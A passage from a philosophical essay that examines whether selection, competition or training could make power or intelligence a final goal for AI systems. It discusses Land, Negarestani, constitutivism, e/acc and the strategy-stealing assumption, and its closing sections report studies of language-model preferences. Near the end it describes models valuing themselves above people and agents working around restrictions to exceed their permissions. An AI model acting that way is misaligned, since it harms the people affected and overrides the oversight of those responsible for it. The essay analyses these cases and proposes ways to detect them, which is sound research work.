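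*A Darkness unto Itself*, an essay on the website &&&, keeps the ability to justify and revise commitments as the test of rational agency, but concedes that current AI systems are becoming more capable of acting even though they aren't acquiring that ability.

In his thesis, Lê objects that both schools' theories are anthropocentric because they model machines on human beings. The abstract of a talk he gave for 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, suggests that a machine might reject both the goals people give it and the goals the neorationalists expect it to choose freely. He may be right about what such a machine would do, but if it ignored general welfare, its behavior wouldn't be evidence that welfare isn't worth caring about.

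Negarestani (2025), in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, makes a related complaint about an article in which Lê defended Land. According to Negarestani, Lê proposes to let time settle the dispute, so that demonstration replaces discussion. Negarestani replies that Lê is offering "only time will tell" as a reason, which is awkward for anyone who says that reasons no longer count. This is a fair objection to using time to settle what is valuable, although waiting may well be the best way to find out which machines get built.

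Negarestani also criticises Land for describing improvement as absolute but obscure and letting commerce guide it. Nobody can defend a change as an improvement if nobody can say, even in principle, what makes it better. Market prices don't provide that explanation, because a price is, in his words, "a signal, not a reason". When a flood doubles the price of bottled water, sellers learn that they can make money by bringing more, but they don't learn from the price whether the rich should drink first.

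### Gandhi's other pill

Land's most interesting argument for an "ought" is in his post "Will-to-Think", a reply to a blogger known as Nyan, who had asked separately whether an unrestrained intelligence explosion was possible, feasible and desirable. Land thinks these questions are connected, because the will-to-think is a desire and so can exist only if someone finds thinking desirable.

Land thinks Yudkowsky's story makes the problem too easy, because Gandhi can foresee that the pill would turn him into a killer. In Land's version, the pill will greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence and may also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't predict how they would change, because only someone who had taken the pill could follow the reasoning that leads to the changes.

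Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks any answer except "no" is "self-destructively contradictory". Gandhi relies on thought to decide whether to take the pill. If he refuses in order to protect his present values, he puts them above the thinking he uses to defend them. Someone who refuses to think about the question avoids the contradiction but has no argument. Land then asks which of the two sides would win a contest, but the answer doesn't help decide whether Gandhi ought to take the pill.

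Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a slower way to become more intelligent that is less likely to disturb his values. He could first try to work out what would make a change of values a corruption or a correction. Or he could test the pill. Suppose he would prevent 100 deaths without it. With it he would prevent 1,000 if he kept his concern for other people, and cause 500 if he lost it. He thinks the two are equally likely. With a reliable test he could find out which would happen, but 20 people would die because of the delay.

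| Option | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | 100 |
| Take it at once | 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 500 = 250 |
| Test it, then take it only if his concern would survive | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 530 |

Testing is by far the best plan. If no test were available and he thought he had only a 30% chance of keeping his concern, taking the pill would score −50, so he should refuse it. He doesn't contradict himself in either case. He is using his intelligence to decide whether to change it, as a surgeon might use her skill to decide she is too tired to operate.

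Land could object to the numbers because, in his story, Gandhi can't anticipate the changes. But if Gandhi can't estimate anything about them, he has no better reason to take the pill than to refuse it. Land presumably means that the cleverer Gandhi would be a better judge of the right thing to do. If there is a right thing to do and intelligence helps people find it, then intelligence is valuable for that reason. If "the right thing" only means whatever the cleverer Gandhi wants, it isn't clear why the present Gandhi should trust him.

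Someone can also trust thought as a guide without making it a final goal. A climber who trusts her guide more than anyone else on the mountain still wants to reach the summit, and she doesn't want as many guides as possible. Land is probably right that nobody can argue against all thinking without thinking. But this only commits the arguer to thinking about one question for a while, as a man lying awake might before deciding to stop and go to sleep. It doesn't commit the arguer to maximising thought for ever.

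Land calls superhuman intelligence Pythia, after the oracle at Delphi. He argues that whatever we consistently want leads through Pythia, so Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani points out that "want" changes its meaning during the argument. It first refers to a goal, then to something that every route to the goal must pass through, and finally to a supposed true desire. He gives the example of oxygen, which he needs in order to write.

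He also answers Land's allusion to the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who thought that indirect methods of production often yield more. A man who spends a week weaving a net may catch far more fish than one who spends the week grabbing at them. An even less direct method might work better still, but its purpose would still be to catch fish.

Land might say instead that a superior mind would solve any problem better than we could, so creating such minds should come before everything else. But it matters whose problem the mind is trying to solve. A brilliant surgeon can save a patient more reliably than a mediocre one, but can also more easily steal a kidney undetected. Gandhi has to worry about that kind of misuse because the pill might change what he wants.

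Perfect rationality wouldn't remove the worry, since expected utility theory would still permit an agent to prefer outcomes with more deaths. Thinking carefully about ethics doesn't always change people's values either. Some people decide that no values are objectively correct and keep the ones they have.

Land's supporters sometimes appeal to history. More intelligent animals also seem more curious, and our distant ancestors could not have understood representative democracy, let alone approved of it. Few of us wish they had prevented our existence to protect their values. But we are judging by the values that the change produced, and Gandhi would do the same after taking the pill, even if it had made him a murderer. The trend from mosquitoes to people may be evidence about what still cleverer beings will want, but because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", it doesn't establish what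 they ought to want.

### What Taylor keeps

Taylor accepts part of Land's argument. She thinks people who speak of protecting "human values" often assume that these values are definite enough to apply to the whole universe. A rabbit may have preferences about grass and foxes, but it has none about how to arrange the stars into computers. People's values are only somewhat more definite. Someone who cares about her family might have to think for a long time before she knew whether a copy of her brother running on a computer counted as family.

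Taylor therefore considers it foolish to freeze our current values and hand them to a powerful machine. Thinking is the only way to turn vague concerns into preferences about unfamiliar things, and she trusts the values people would have after reflection more than the ones they started with.

In this defence, thinking helps settle what we want, whereas yeast only helps us make the bread we already want. So Land has a good argument against anyone who would refuse all reflection to keep their values exactly as they are. The argument is weaker against Gandhi, who could reflect for years without taking a pill that might make him indifferent to murder.

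Taylor says the will-to-think is compatible with other values, such as wanting to have friends, as long as they leave a person motivated to think. She also limits her defence mainly to humans. She thinks Land hasn't shown that a machine with a fixed utility function is impossible, and that such a machine might already think a great deal without changing its goal.

She does expect very different advanced machines to agree about most things for the first million years or so. Whether a machine wanted a good future for humanity or paperclips, it would want to build computers out of much of the Earth, collect the Sun's energy and send out probes. The machines would disagree about what she calls "luxury consumerism" in the far future. This is a striking account of instrumental convergence, but it probably understates the early disagreement. A machine that cared about people might leave the Earth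 alone because most people would like to keep it.

### From what action is to what agents should do

Katsafanas gives the most careful argument from a theory of drives to an "ought". He defends a form of *constitutivism*, the view that some standards apply to us because of what it is to act at all. Chess shows how this could work. Trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, so someone who moves the pieces only to make attractive patterns isn't playing it. A player who gives away her queen for nothing has therefore made a bad move, even if we don't assume that checkmate is good, because she was already aiming at it.

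Roughly, Katsafanas argues as follows:

1. If having a certain aim is part of what makes something an action, then every action has that aim.
2. An aim sets a standard. Whatever has the aim and doesn't achieve it is, to that extent, unsuccessful.
3. Drives motivate the actions that human beings deliberate about.
4. A drive seeks its own activity as well as some result, and this means seeking resistance to overcome.
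5. So every such action aims, among other things, at meeting and overcoming resistance.
6. So everyone who acts has some reason to seek and overcome resistance, and some reason to reject values that conflict with doing so.

A morality that treated comfort as the highest good would probably fail by this standard. The argument has an advantage over Land's, because Katsafanas explains how a fact about an activity could lead to a standard for it. Its conclusion is modest, because the reason it provides is one among several, and other reasons can outweigh it. A person also still needs other ends to decide which resistance to look for. Even if every step is right, it doesn't follow that power is the only end worth having.

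The fifth step is hard to believe even of people, since someone who moves a chair nearer the fire doesn't seem to want the chair to be heavy. The philosopher David Enoch attacked the strategy itself in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He imagines someone who accepts that no one counts as an agent without the special aim, but asks why they should care about being an agent. This person would be just as happy to be a *shmagent*, who is much like an agent but lacks that aim. If they need a reason to be an agent, the constitutivist has to supply another "ought", but the argument was supposed to work without one.

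Luca Ferrero's "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009) develops the natural reply that we can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. We do everything else, including playing chess, as agents. Even asking whether we have reason to be agents is an exercise of agency, because it involves weighing reasons. This argument resembles Land's claim that nobody can reject thought without thinking, but Ferrero uses it to defend standards for agency in general, which could require much less than endless intelligence.

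Enoch thinks that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. Suppose guards force a prisoner to play chess every day. He may have no reason to want checkmate, and he could make legal moves without trying to win. A constitutivist can answer that this prisoner isn't aiming at checkmate, whereas every agent does have the aim that constitutivists consider part of agency. Criticising an agent for failing at that aim is different from ordering her to adopt it, because she is already trying to achieve it.

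This answer seems right but incomplete. A man with a compulsion to count lamp posts fails by his own standard when he misses one, but he may have no good reason to count them and might be better off without the aim. Katsafanas's argument depends on it mattering that the aim he describes is impossible to give up, and philosophers still disagree about whether that matters.

### A shmagent made of metal

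Enoch's character is hard to imagine as a human being, but engineers may be able to build something like him. The freight machine's score is the amount delivered plus λ for each unit of resistance it overcomes. If λ is greater than zero, the machine has something like the aim that Katsafanas describes. If an engineer sets λ to zero, the machine takes whichever route delivers the most freight, however hard that route is. It can still compare routes, predict storms and change its plans when a port closes.

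A constitutivist could say that this second machine acts. Then action doesn't require the aim of overcoming resistance, and the fifth step is false for agents in general. Or the constitutivist could say that the machine doesn't act, because it has no drives in Katsafanas's sense. Then the argument produces no standard for the machine, which would be a shmagent but might still run the world's shipping very well.

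Katsafanas could easily accept either answer, since the third and fourth steps of his argument are about human motivation. But anyone who wants to use his argument to support Lê would have to show that intelligence alone is enough to give an agent the aim, and the machine with λ at zero can be as intelligent as its makers can make it.

The reply about inescapability also changes when machines are involved. None of us can step outside agency and decide whether to be an agent, but an engineer can decide whether the machine she is building will enjoy a struggle. She needs reasons for that decision, and "all agents enjoy a struggle" can't be one of them if she is free to build an agent that doesn't.

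A machine trained to imitate people might pick up a liking for difficulty. The standard might then apply to the machine as it does to us, because the machine learned from human examples. A machine trained on something different might not have the liking.

The neorationalists face a version of Enoch's objection too. Negarestani writes that revision is "internal to what it means to be committed". He may well be right, but a machine could produce sentences that look like commitments without regarding itself as bound by them. Telling it that it wasn't committed to anything would give it no reason to change, just as telling someone who is only arranging chess pieces that he isn't playing chess gives him no reason to follow the rules. Negarestani can still say how people should treat such a machine. He thinks they shouldn't grant it authority, because nobody can question or correct it. If a machine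 could bind itself by norms, he thinks people would owe it recognition and would have no right to treat it as a tool.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism moves almost openly from describing a tendency to treating it as a norm. Its founders, who wrote as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, want people to develop AI as fast as possible. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a quantum computing researcher who started an AI hardware company. Giulio Prisco, a former physicist and the president of the Italian Transhumanist Association, gives a friendly account of the argument from physics in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)* (2024).

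The argument begins with the second law of thermodynamics. A closed system moves towards equilibrium, where its entropy, a measure of disorder, is highest. Gas that starts in one corner of a box spreads out to fill it. A living thing avoids equilibrium for a while by taking in usable energy and giving off waste heat. Prisco takes a theory proposed by the physicist Jeremy England to mean that such pockets of order make the disorder of the universe grow faster. He compares the universe to a room that gets untidy slowly by itself but much faster with a teenager in it.

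Prisco infers that, "to align ourselves with the thermodynamic will of the universe", people must create highly ordered systems such as Land's techno-capitalist machine and make them grow. Even if the physics is right, this doesn't follow. "Will" suggests that the universe has a purpose, and "align" suggests that people ought to share it. The second law implies neither, since gas fills a box without having a purpose and people have no duty to let it spread.

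It is also unclear what the "ought" would recommend. A barrel of oil adds about the same amount of entropy whether someone burns it in a field or in a power station that supplies a hospital. A defender could favor the hospital because the people it saves will build things that use far more energy later, but that amounts to recommending whatever produces the most entropy in the long run, and we could still ask why anybody should want that.

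The argument also makes intelligence only a means to disorder if people should build superintelligent machines because these will speed up the growth of disorder. That is an odd position for a movement so attached to intelligence. In a post called "Extropy", Land instead equates a thing's working with a local *reduction* in entropy. The two processes can occur together, as in a refrigerator, which cools its contents and warms the kitchen, but someone can value the local order without valuing the disorder produced elsewhere.

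Prisco has doubts about Land's version, which he finds indifferent to people's hopes and sufferings. He argues that people are part of the universe, so their will is part of its will, and the universe can't be completely indifferent to them. He would like an effective accelerationism "with a human face", at least "as far as possible".

This is probably the best answer available to someone who wants to keep talking about the will of the universe, and it does include human concerns, but it includes all of them. The people who want to stop AI development are part of the universe too, so their will must also be part of its will, although Prisco calls their proposals ridiculous. We therefore can't use the will of the universe to decide which side to take.

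Prisco also says that our cosmic duty comes before other things, and that giving life to a superior species would be "a beautiful destiny". These are value judgements, and he could begin his argument with them. Someone who thinks it would be good for intelligent life to spread to the stars can use physics to work out how it might happen and how much energy it would take. Hume wouldn't object to that argument, because its premises already include an "ought". Opponents could then dispute whether the spread of intelligence is worth the risk to people alive now, and neither side could settle that with thermodynamics.

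## Could selection or training turn power or intelligence into a final goal?

Machines that want power or intelligence for its own sake might outcompete machines that don't. After enough competition, most of the survivors would then have the goal that Land and Lê predict. This could happen even if nobody ought to have that goal and no machine discovers it by reflecting on its purposes.

Land gives the underlying idea in his blog post "Hell-Baked". He calls his position Social Darwinist, meaning that "Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". Evolution works by killing off most of the variants that chance produces, and people are among its products, so he concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He thinks that anything that escapes this culling degenerates, whether a gene, a person or a culture.

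Land is right that some traits last only as long as selection maintains them. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations often have no working eyes, because poor eyesight no longer puts a fish at a disadvantage. But selection also produces things that limit selection. An immune system stops bacteria from competing freely for the body's resources, and a government can stop dairies from watering down their milk to undercut competitors. Land could reply that a country which limits competition at home must still compete with countries that don't. Whether it loses depends on how large a disadvantage the limits create, and the argument about machines depends on the size of a similar disadvantage.

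### What does a narrow goal cost?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that goals which agents pursue by becoming more intelligent, keeping their options open and understanding the world better have a "systematic Darwinian advantage" among agents that compete and improve themselves in rich environments.

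Defenders of orthogonality can accept much of this, because their thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones competition favours. The selection argument may still matter more in practice, because companies train their systems rather than designing each goal from scratch.

According to the essay, a machine devoted to paperclips has to keep its idea of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. All this takes computing power. A rival that cares directly about general ability can skip these tasks and use that computing power for growth.

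The essay gives no figure for the loss caused by the extra work, so suppose two populations of machines start at the same size and grow by the same factor each cycle, but the one with the narrow goal then loses 1% of its size to that work. After 500 cycles, it would be about 0.7% as large as the other population (0.99^500).

| Cost per cycle | Relative size after 500 cycles | Cycles until it is half its rival's size |
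|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 0.01% | 95% | about 6,900 |
| 0 | 100% | never |

If the narrow goal puts machines at a 1% disadvantage, the machines with that goal almost disappear. At 0.01%, an observer would hardly notice a difference, and with no disadvantage nothing changes. The whole argument therefore depends on the size of the disadvantage, which nobody has measured.

The disadvantage of a narrow goal also depends on whether the extra work it requires grows with the population. Suppose both populations start with 100 units and double every cycle, but before each doubling the one with the narrow goal uses 1 unit, whatever its size, to work out what counts as a paperclip. It never falls below 98% of its rival's size. The amount of this work could well be fixed, because one machine could do it and send the answer to the rest. Checking that every new machine still has the paperclip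 goal would probably take more resources as the number of machines grew.

An experimenter could try to measure the growth disadvantage by running both kinds of machine in a simulated economy. If growth typically varied by about 10 percentage points between runs for unrelated reasons, she would need roughly 800 runs of each kind to detect a difference of 1 point with reasonable confidence, and about 8 million to detect a difference of 0.01 points. Yet a disadvantage too small to detect this way could still decide a very long contest, since a disadvantage of 0.01% per cycle would leave one population at about 0.005% of the other's size after 100,000 cycles.

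### Competing without wanting to compete

The usual reply to the selection argument is that a machine loses almost nothing by pursuing power only as a means. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this reply in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), using the AI researcher Paul Christiano's name for it, the *strategy-stealing assumption*. On this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser can gather resources in exactly the same way, and the two need to differ only when they eventually use those resources.

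By the same reasoning, the paperclip maximiser need not lose to a rival that wants power for its own sake. It could store a description of paperclips and some samples, spend a million years on growth, and wait until it is ready to make paperclips before working out what the description means in terms of the latest physics.

Selection can't separate machines that want power for its own sake from machines that want it as a means if the two kinds behave alike. Suppose one machine in a thousand wants power for its own sake, and the rest want it as a means to various other goals. If they all grow at the same rate, the proportion will be the same after a million cycles, apart from chance fluctuations. Selection would have made power-seeking machines widespread without much changing the mix of their final goals.

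*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* answers that copying a strategy once is not enough, because a machine also has to keep its motives working through long reflection, changes in its understanding of the world and unforeseen events. This is a reasonable point about machines with fragile goals. But a machine whose goal drifts from paperclips to staples has as much reason to gather resources as before, so the drift needn't slow it down, even though it is disastrous for the original goal.

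Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption can fail. His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn nearly everything there to get to the next galaxy 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, and neither would a utilitarian. Here the difference in final goals changes how the agents behave, so selection can act on it.

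Whether the locust would win depends on facts about space travel and war. If a defender can hold a galaxy with a small part of its resources, arriving slightly later may not matter much, since the locust can't take what others already hold. Carlsmith is surprised that some people he has met are confident that war in space would favour the defender.

He separates this problem from ordinary arms races. Two countries that both want to spend less on weapons can gain from a treaty if each can check that the other complies. A paperclip maximiser and a utilitarian could similarly agree not to waste galaxies in a race. But the locust would gain nothing from such an agreement, because it wants to burn galaxies.

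Agents with scruples may have other handicaps. Some won't lie or steal, and some won't use a strategy that causes great suffering, even when it works best. An agent that wants to keep humans alive has to defend their vulnerable bodies. Carlsmith adds that an agent that doesn't care what its successors value avoids the effort other agents put into keeping their values from changing.

This last saving of resources is a problem for Land as well as for the paperclip maximiser, because a machine that wants intelligence to keep growing has a reason to make sure its successors want that too, and so has a goal to guard. The agent with nothing to guard is one that copies itself and doesn't care what the copy does. If guarding a goal were the main use of resources in a contest, selection would favour this indifference over a love of power or intelligence.

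The shipping company may also have more than one way to grow. It could buy ports or charter ships, and if it couldn't tell which would eventually bring it more power, some other preference could decide. A machine that liked ships might choose the ships and lose nothing by it. Even under fierce competition, a machine could therefore keep a second final goal and act on it when the most competitive options are tied or it can't tell which option is most competitive.

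### Does competition favour intelligence?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a stronger claim for intelligence than for power in general. Intelligence helps an animal in many ways of life, whereas a claw helps in only one, and the essay calls intelligence "adaptation to adaptation itself". It argues that a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips has stopped improving, so better machines will eventually overrun it.

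One reader objected that ants are not very clever but have been enormously successful because they fit their surroundings. Software can copy itself with little time or computation, and it can borrow useful tricks from competitors much more easily than animals can. A huge number of simple, varied programs might therefore beat a few brilliant ones. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

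People could probably wipe out many kinds of ant, but the reply concerns cases where a clever species has a reason to remove a simple one. In most places people and ants live side by side, which suggests that competition can reward different amounts of intelligence at the same time.

Thinking also uses energy, which a machine could otherwise spend on making copies of itself. Suppose its growth depends on how much of its energy it spends on thinking:

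| Energy spent on thinking | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 55% |

In a hypothetical example, a machine that cares only about growth spends 20% of its energy on thinking, while one that also values thinking for its own sake might spend 30%. After 20 cycles, the second machine is about 53% as large as the first, and after 100 cycles it is about 4% as large. In this example, wanting intelligence for its own sake is a narrow goal that slows growth, just as wanting paperclips would be.

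A follower of Land could object that the table leaves out discovery. A machine that thinks more than seems worthwhile now may later find a new source of energy, as people did when they learned to farm and then to burn coal. It may also win wars against larger but less intelligent opponents. This is a good objection while large discoveries remain, and it could justify a great deal of thinking.

But if discoveries bring in at least as many resources as it takes to find them, a machine whose only goal is growth has reason to look for them too. If that machine misjudges how much thinking would help and does too little, a machine that values thinking for its own sake may do better by luck. Once there is little left to discover, valuing thinking for its own sake becomes a disadvantage again. Selection might then favor the simplest device that can travel, find energy and copy itself. Land's argument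 relies on selection having no limits, so anyone who accepts it has to consider that selection might end with such devices rather than with ever-greater minds.

### A winner with no rivals

Competition could also end early. In the literature on AI, a *singleton* is a single decision-making agency that controls everything at the highest level. If a paperclip maximiser became one, its narrow goal would slow its growth but would no longer help a rival overtake it. In the example where the narrow goal causes a disadvantage of 1% per cycle, a population with that goal that starts at twice its rival's size keeps its lead for about 69 cycles. If it can disarm the rival in that time, the rival's faster growth no longer decides the outcome.

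*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection and replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats, and control its descendants across enormous distances. These problems are hard, and a singleton that stopped getting smarter might lose control. Supporters of this view compare such a singleton to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated the world they knew and later fell apart.

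Hard problems give a singleton a reason to be intelligent, but it could still be staying in control only to make paperclips. The empires are also an imperfect comparison, because they had unconquered neighbours and relied on governors and soldiers with ambitions of their own. A machine could staff its empire with copies of itself and inspect them.

Knowing where a goal came from gives an agent a reason to drop it only if the agent also wants its goals to have a different kind of origin. Few parents love their children less after learning that this love came from evolution. Similarly, a machine reflective enough to conquer the world would probably notice that its goal was a by-product of training, as the essay also suggests, but it could still keep the goal.

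Some people accept much of Land's forecast and dread it. They use his name "Pythia" for a machine that has lost every value except the desire to increase its own power. They argue that because power compounds, an agent that invests less in its own power than it could will fall behind one that invests more. They think this could happen even within a singleton, since its parts may compete with one another. If one part is slightly better at getting resources from the others, it grows, and the machine's original goal may gradually lose its influence.

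Even so, they hope for what physicists call a *metastable* state, which can last for a very long time although a more stable one exists. A machine could compare itself with earlier versions and restore an old one if its goal had changed. Suppose an error has a one-in-a-million chance of altering the goal in each cycle. Over a million cycles, the machine has only about a 37% chance of avoiding every such error. If it keeps three copies of the goal and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two, the goal is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same cycle. If errors are independent, the chance of that over a million cycles is about three in a million.

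This works well against random damage. It protects much less against a change that all three copies would make for the same reason, such as a new theory of physics in which the goal no longer makes sense. It also doesn't correct a goal that was wrong from the start.

### Training as a kind of selection

Current AI systems are products of training, not of thousands of cycles of war and reproduction. Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it scores better on some task. Like natural selection, this process depends on what the network does, without any direct check of what goals it has.

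Suppose engineers train a network on 1,000 tasks, and extra computing time helps with every one. A network with computing time as a final goal could get the same score as a network that seeks it only to do the task. Now suppose that in ten of the tasks extra computing time is useless and obtaining it lowers the score by 5 points. The network with computing time as a final goal takes it anyway and loses 50 points in total, so training will tend to weaken that goal. Power could therefore survive as a final goal in a system whose training never penalized it for taking power it didn't need.

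Training could also favour such a goal. A network with limited capacity might do better with a standing preference for computing time, because working out from scratch why it would be useful takes computation. The preference would start as a shortcut and become a final goal only if it persisted after it stopped being useful, like a miser's love of money.

A machine might also outgrow its original goal because its parts develop unevenly. Suppose one part scores possible futures by a simple rule, while other parts predict and plan. If training makes only the planning parts cleverer, they might acquire preferences of their own and steer the machine in ways the simple rule doesn't favour. This is one of the more plausible routes to the change that Land expects, but the new preferences needn't be for power.

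*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* cites humans as an example of goals broadening as intelligence grew. An urge to explore the next valley eventually led to maps of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the desire for status led some people to abstract mathematics and others to ruin their lives over chess. These examples count against the idea that a clever mind must keep its original goals in their most literal form, but they don't show that goals converge on a single end. The essay acknowledges that people still flirt, enjoy dinner and visit Las Vegas.

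Companies also select among trained models when they decide which ones to sell, copy and develop further, so which models spread depends on what companies and their customers reward. Breeders who wanted tame dogs kept the tame ones, so those dogs spread rather than the ones best at escaping. Customers similarly have reason to avoid a program that ignores their instructions and collects resources for itself.

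Some researchers fear that this protection won't last. Competing companies may relax their safety measures, and the systems that then spread may be the ones best at securing their own survival and influence. These researchers call such systems selfish, in the sense that evolution makes many animals selfish. The danger is greatest where customers can't see what a system is doing, or where AI systems make most of the decisions about which AI systems to copy. A program that spreads this way still might not have power as a final goal, but people would have lost much of their ability to select against it.

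### What do present systems prefer?

One way to look for goals in a language model is to ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes, in separate conversations, and see whether a single utility function could account for its answers. A cycle of preferences like the robot's would rule out any simple ranking. For any three outcomes, a model that answered at random would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time. Ten outcomes contain 120 groups of three, so random answers would produce 30 cycles on average. A model with far fewer cycles has somewhat consistent preferences.

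In 2025, researchers who applied the idea of a utility function to language models found that the models' separately sampled preferences were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. In some disturbing cases, models valued themselves above people or had preferences that went against particular individuals, despite their developers' efforts to control them.

The finding on coherence makes it more reasonable to talk about a language model's values, but it doesn't show that those values amount to a desire for power. A model that values itself above a person might be closer to wanting survival than power, and it might want either as a means to something else.

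Another doubt about the method is that a model's answer to a question about outcomes may reflect the stories and arguments in its training data without having much influence on what it does as an agent. Similarly, people who tell a survey that they intend to exercise more may not do so. Consistent answers to many differently worded questions would reduce this doubt, and behaviour that matched those answers in tasks with real consequences would reduce it further.

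If a model prefers more computing power to less, the experimenter should ask again, specifying that the model will never be able to use the extra computing power. This checks whether the model preferred it only as a means.

In the same 2025 research, the researchers also trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, and the change carried over to situations outside the training. This suggests that people can still steer the values of such models. It is some evidence against a strong pull towards power at that level of ability, though this experiment couldn't have detected a pull that appears only in much more capable systems.

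*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists results that would count against its argument. One is that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets when their understanding of the world changes. Another is that systems able to modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general desire for more options. A third is that, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow targets regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence. Surveys of a model's preferences at one moment can't settle whether any of these results holds, because each concerns how goals change or compete over time.

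Reports of what AI agents do in practice are more relevant. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described cases of their agents exceeding what they were allowed to do. Anthropic found that in most of its cases the agent had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. OpenAI suggested that two of its cases might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation for them.

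Most of this behavior looks more like persistence at a task than a desire for power. An agent that wants to finish its work, and gives too little weight to the rules, will sometimes take access it shouldn't have. Instrumental convergence predicts this, but a simple habit of continuing until something works would also produce it. Interfering with someone's website harms them whatever the motive, and a more capable agent with the same habit could do far more damage.

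An agent that wanted power for its own sake should behave differently. It would seek access unrelated to its task, try to keep that access after the task was finished, and accept a worse result on the task in return for more control. Investigators can look for all three behaviors in the records of these incidents. They can also rerun the tasks with an easy, permitted route to success. If the agent takes that route and leaves the extra access alone, it probably wanted the access only to complete the task.
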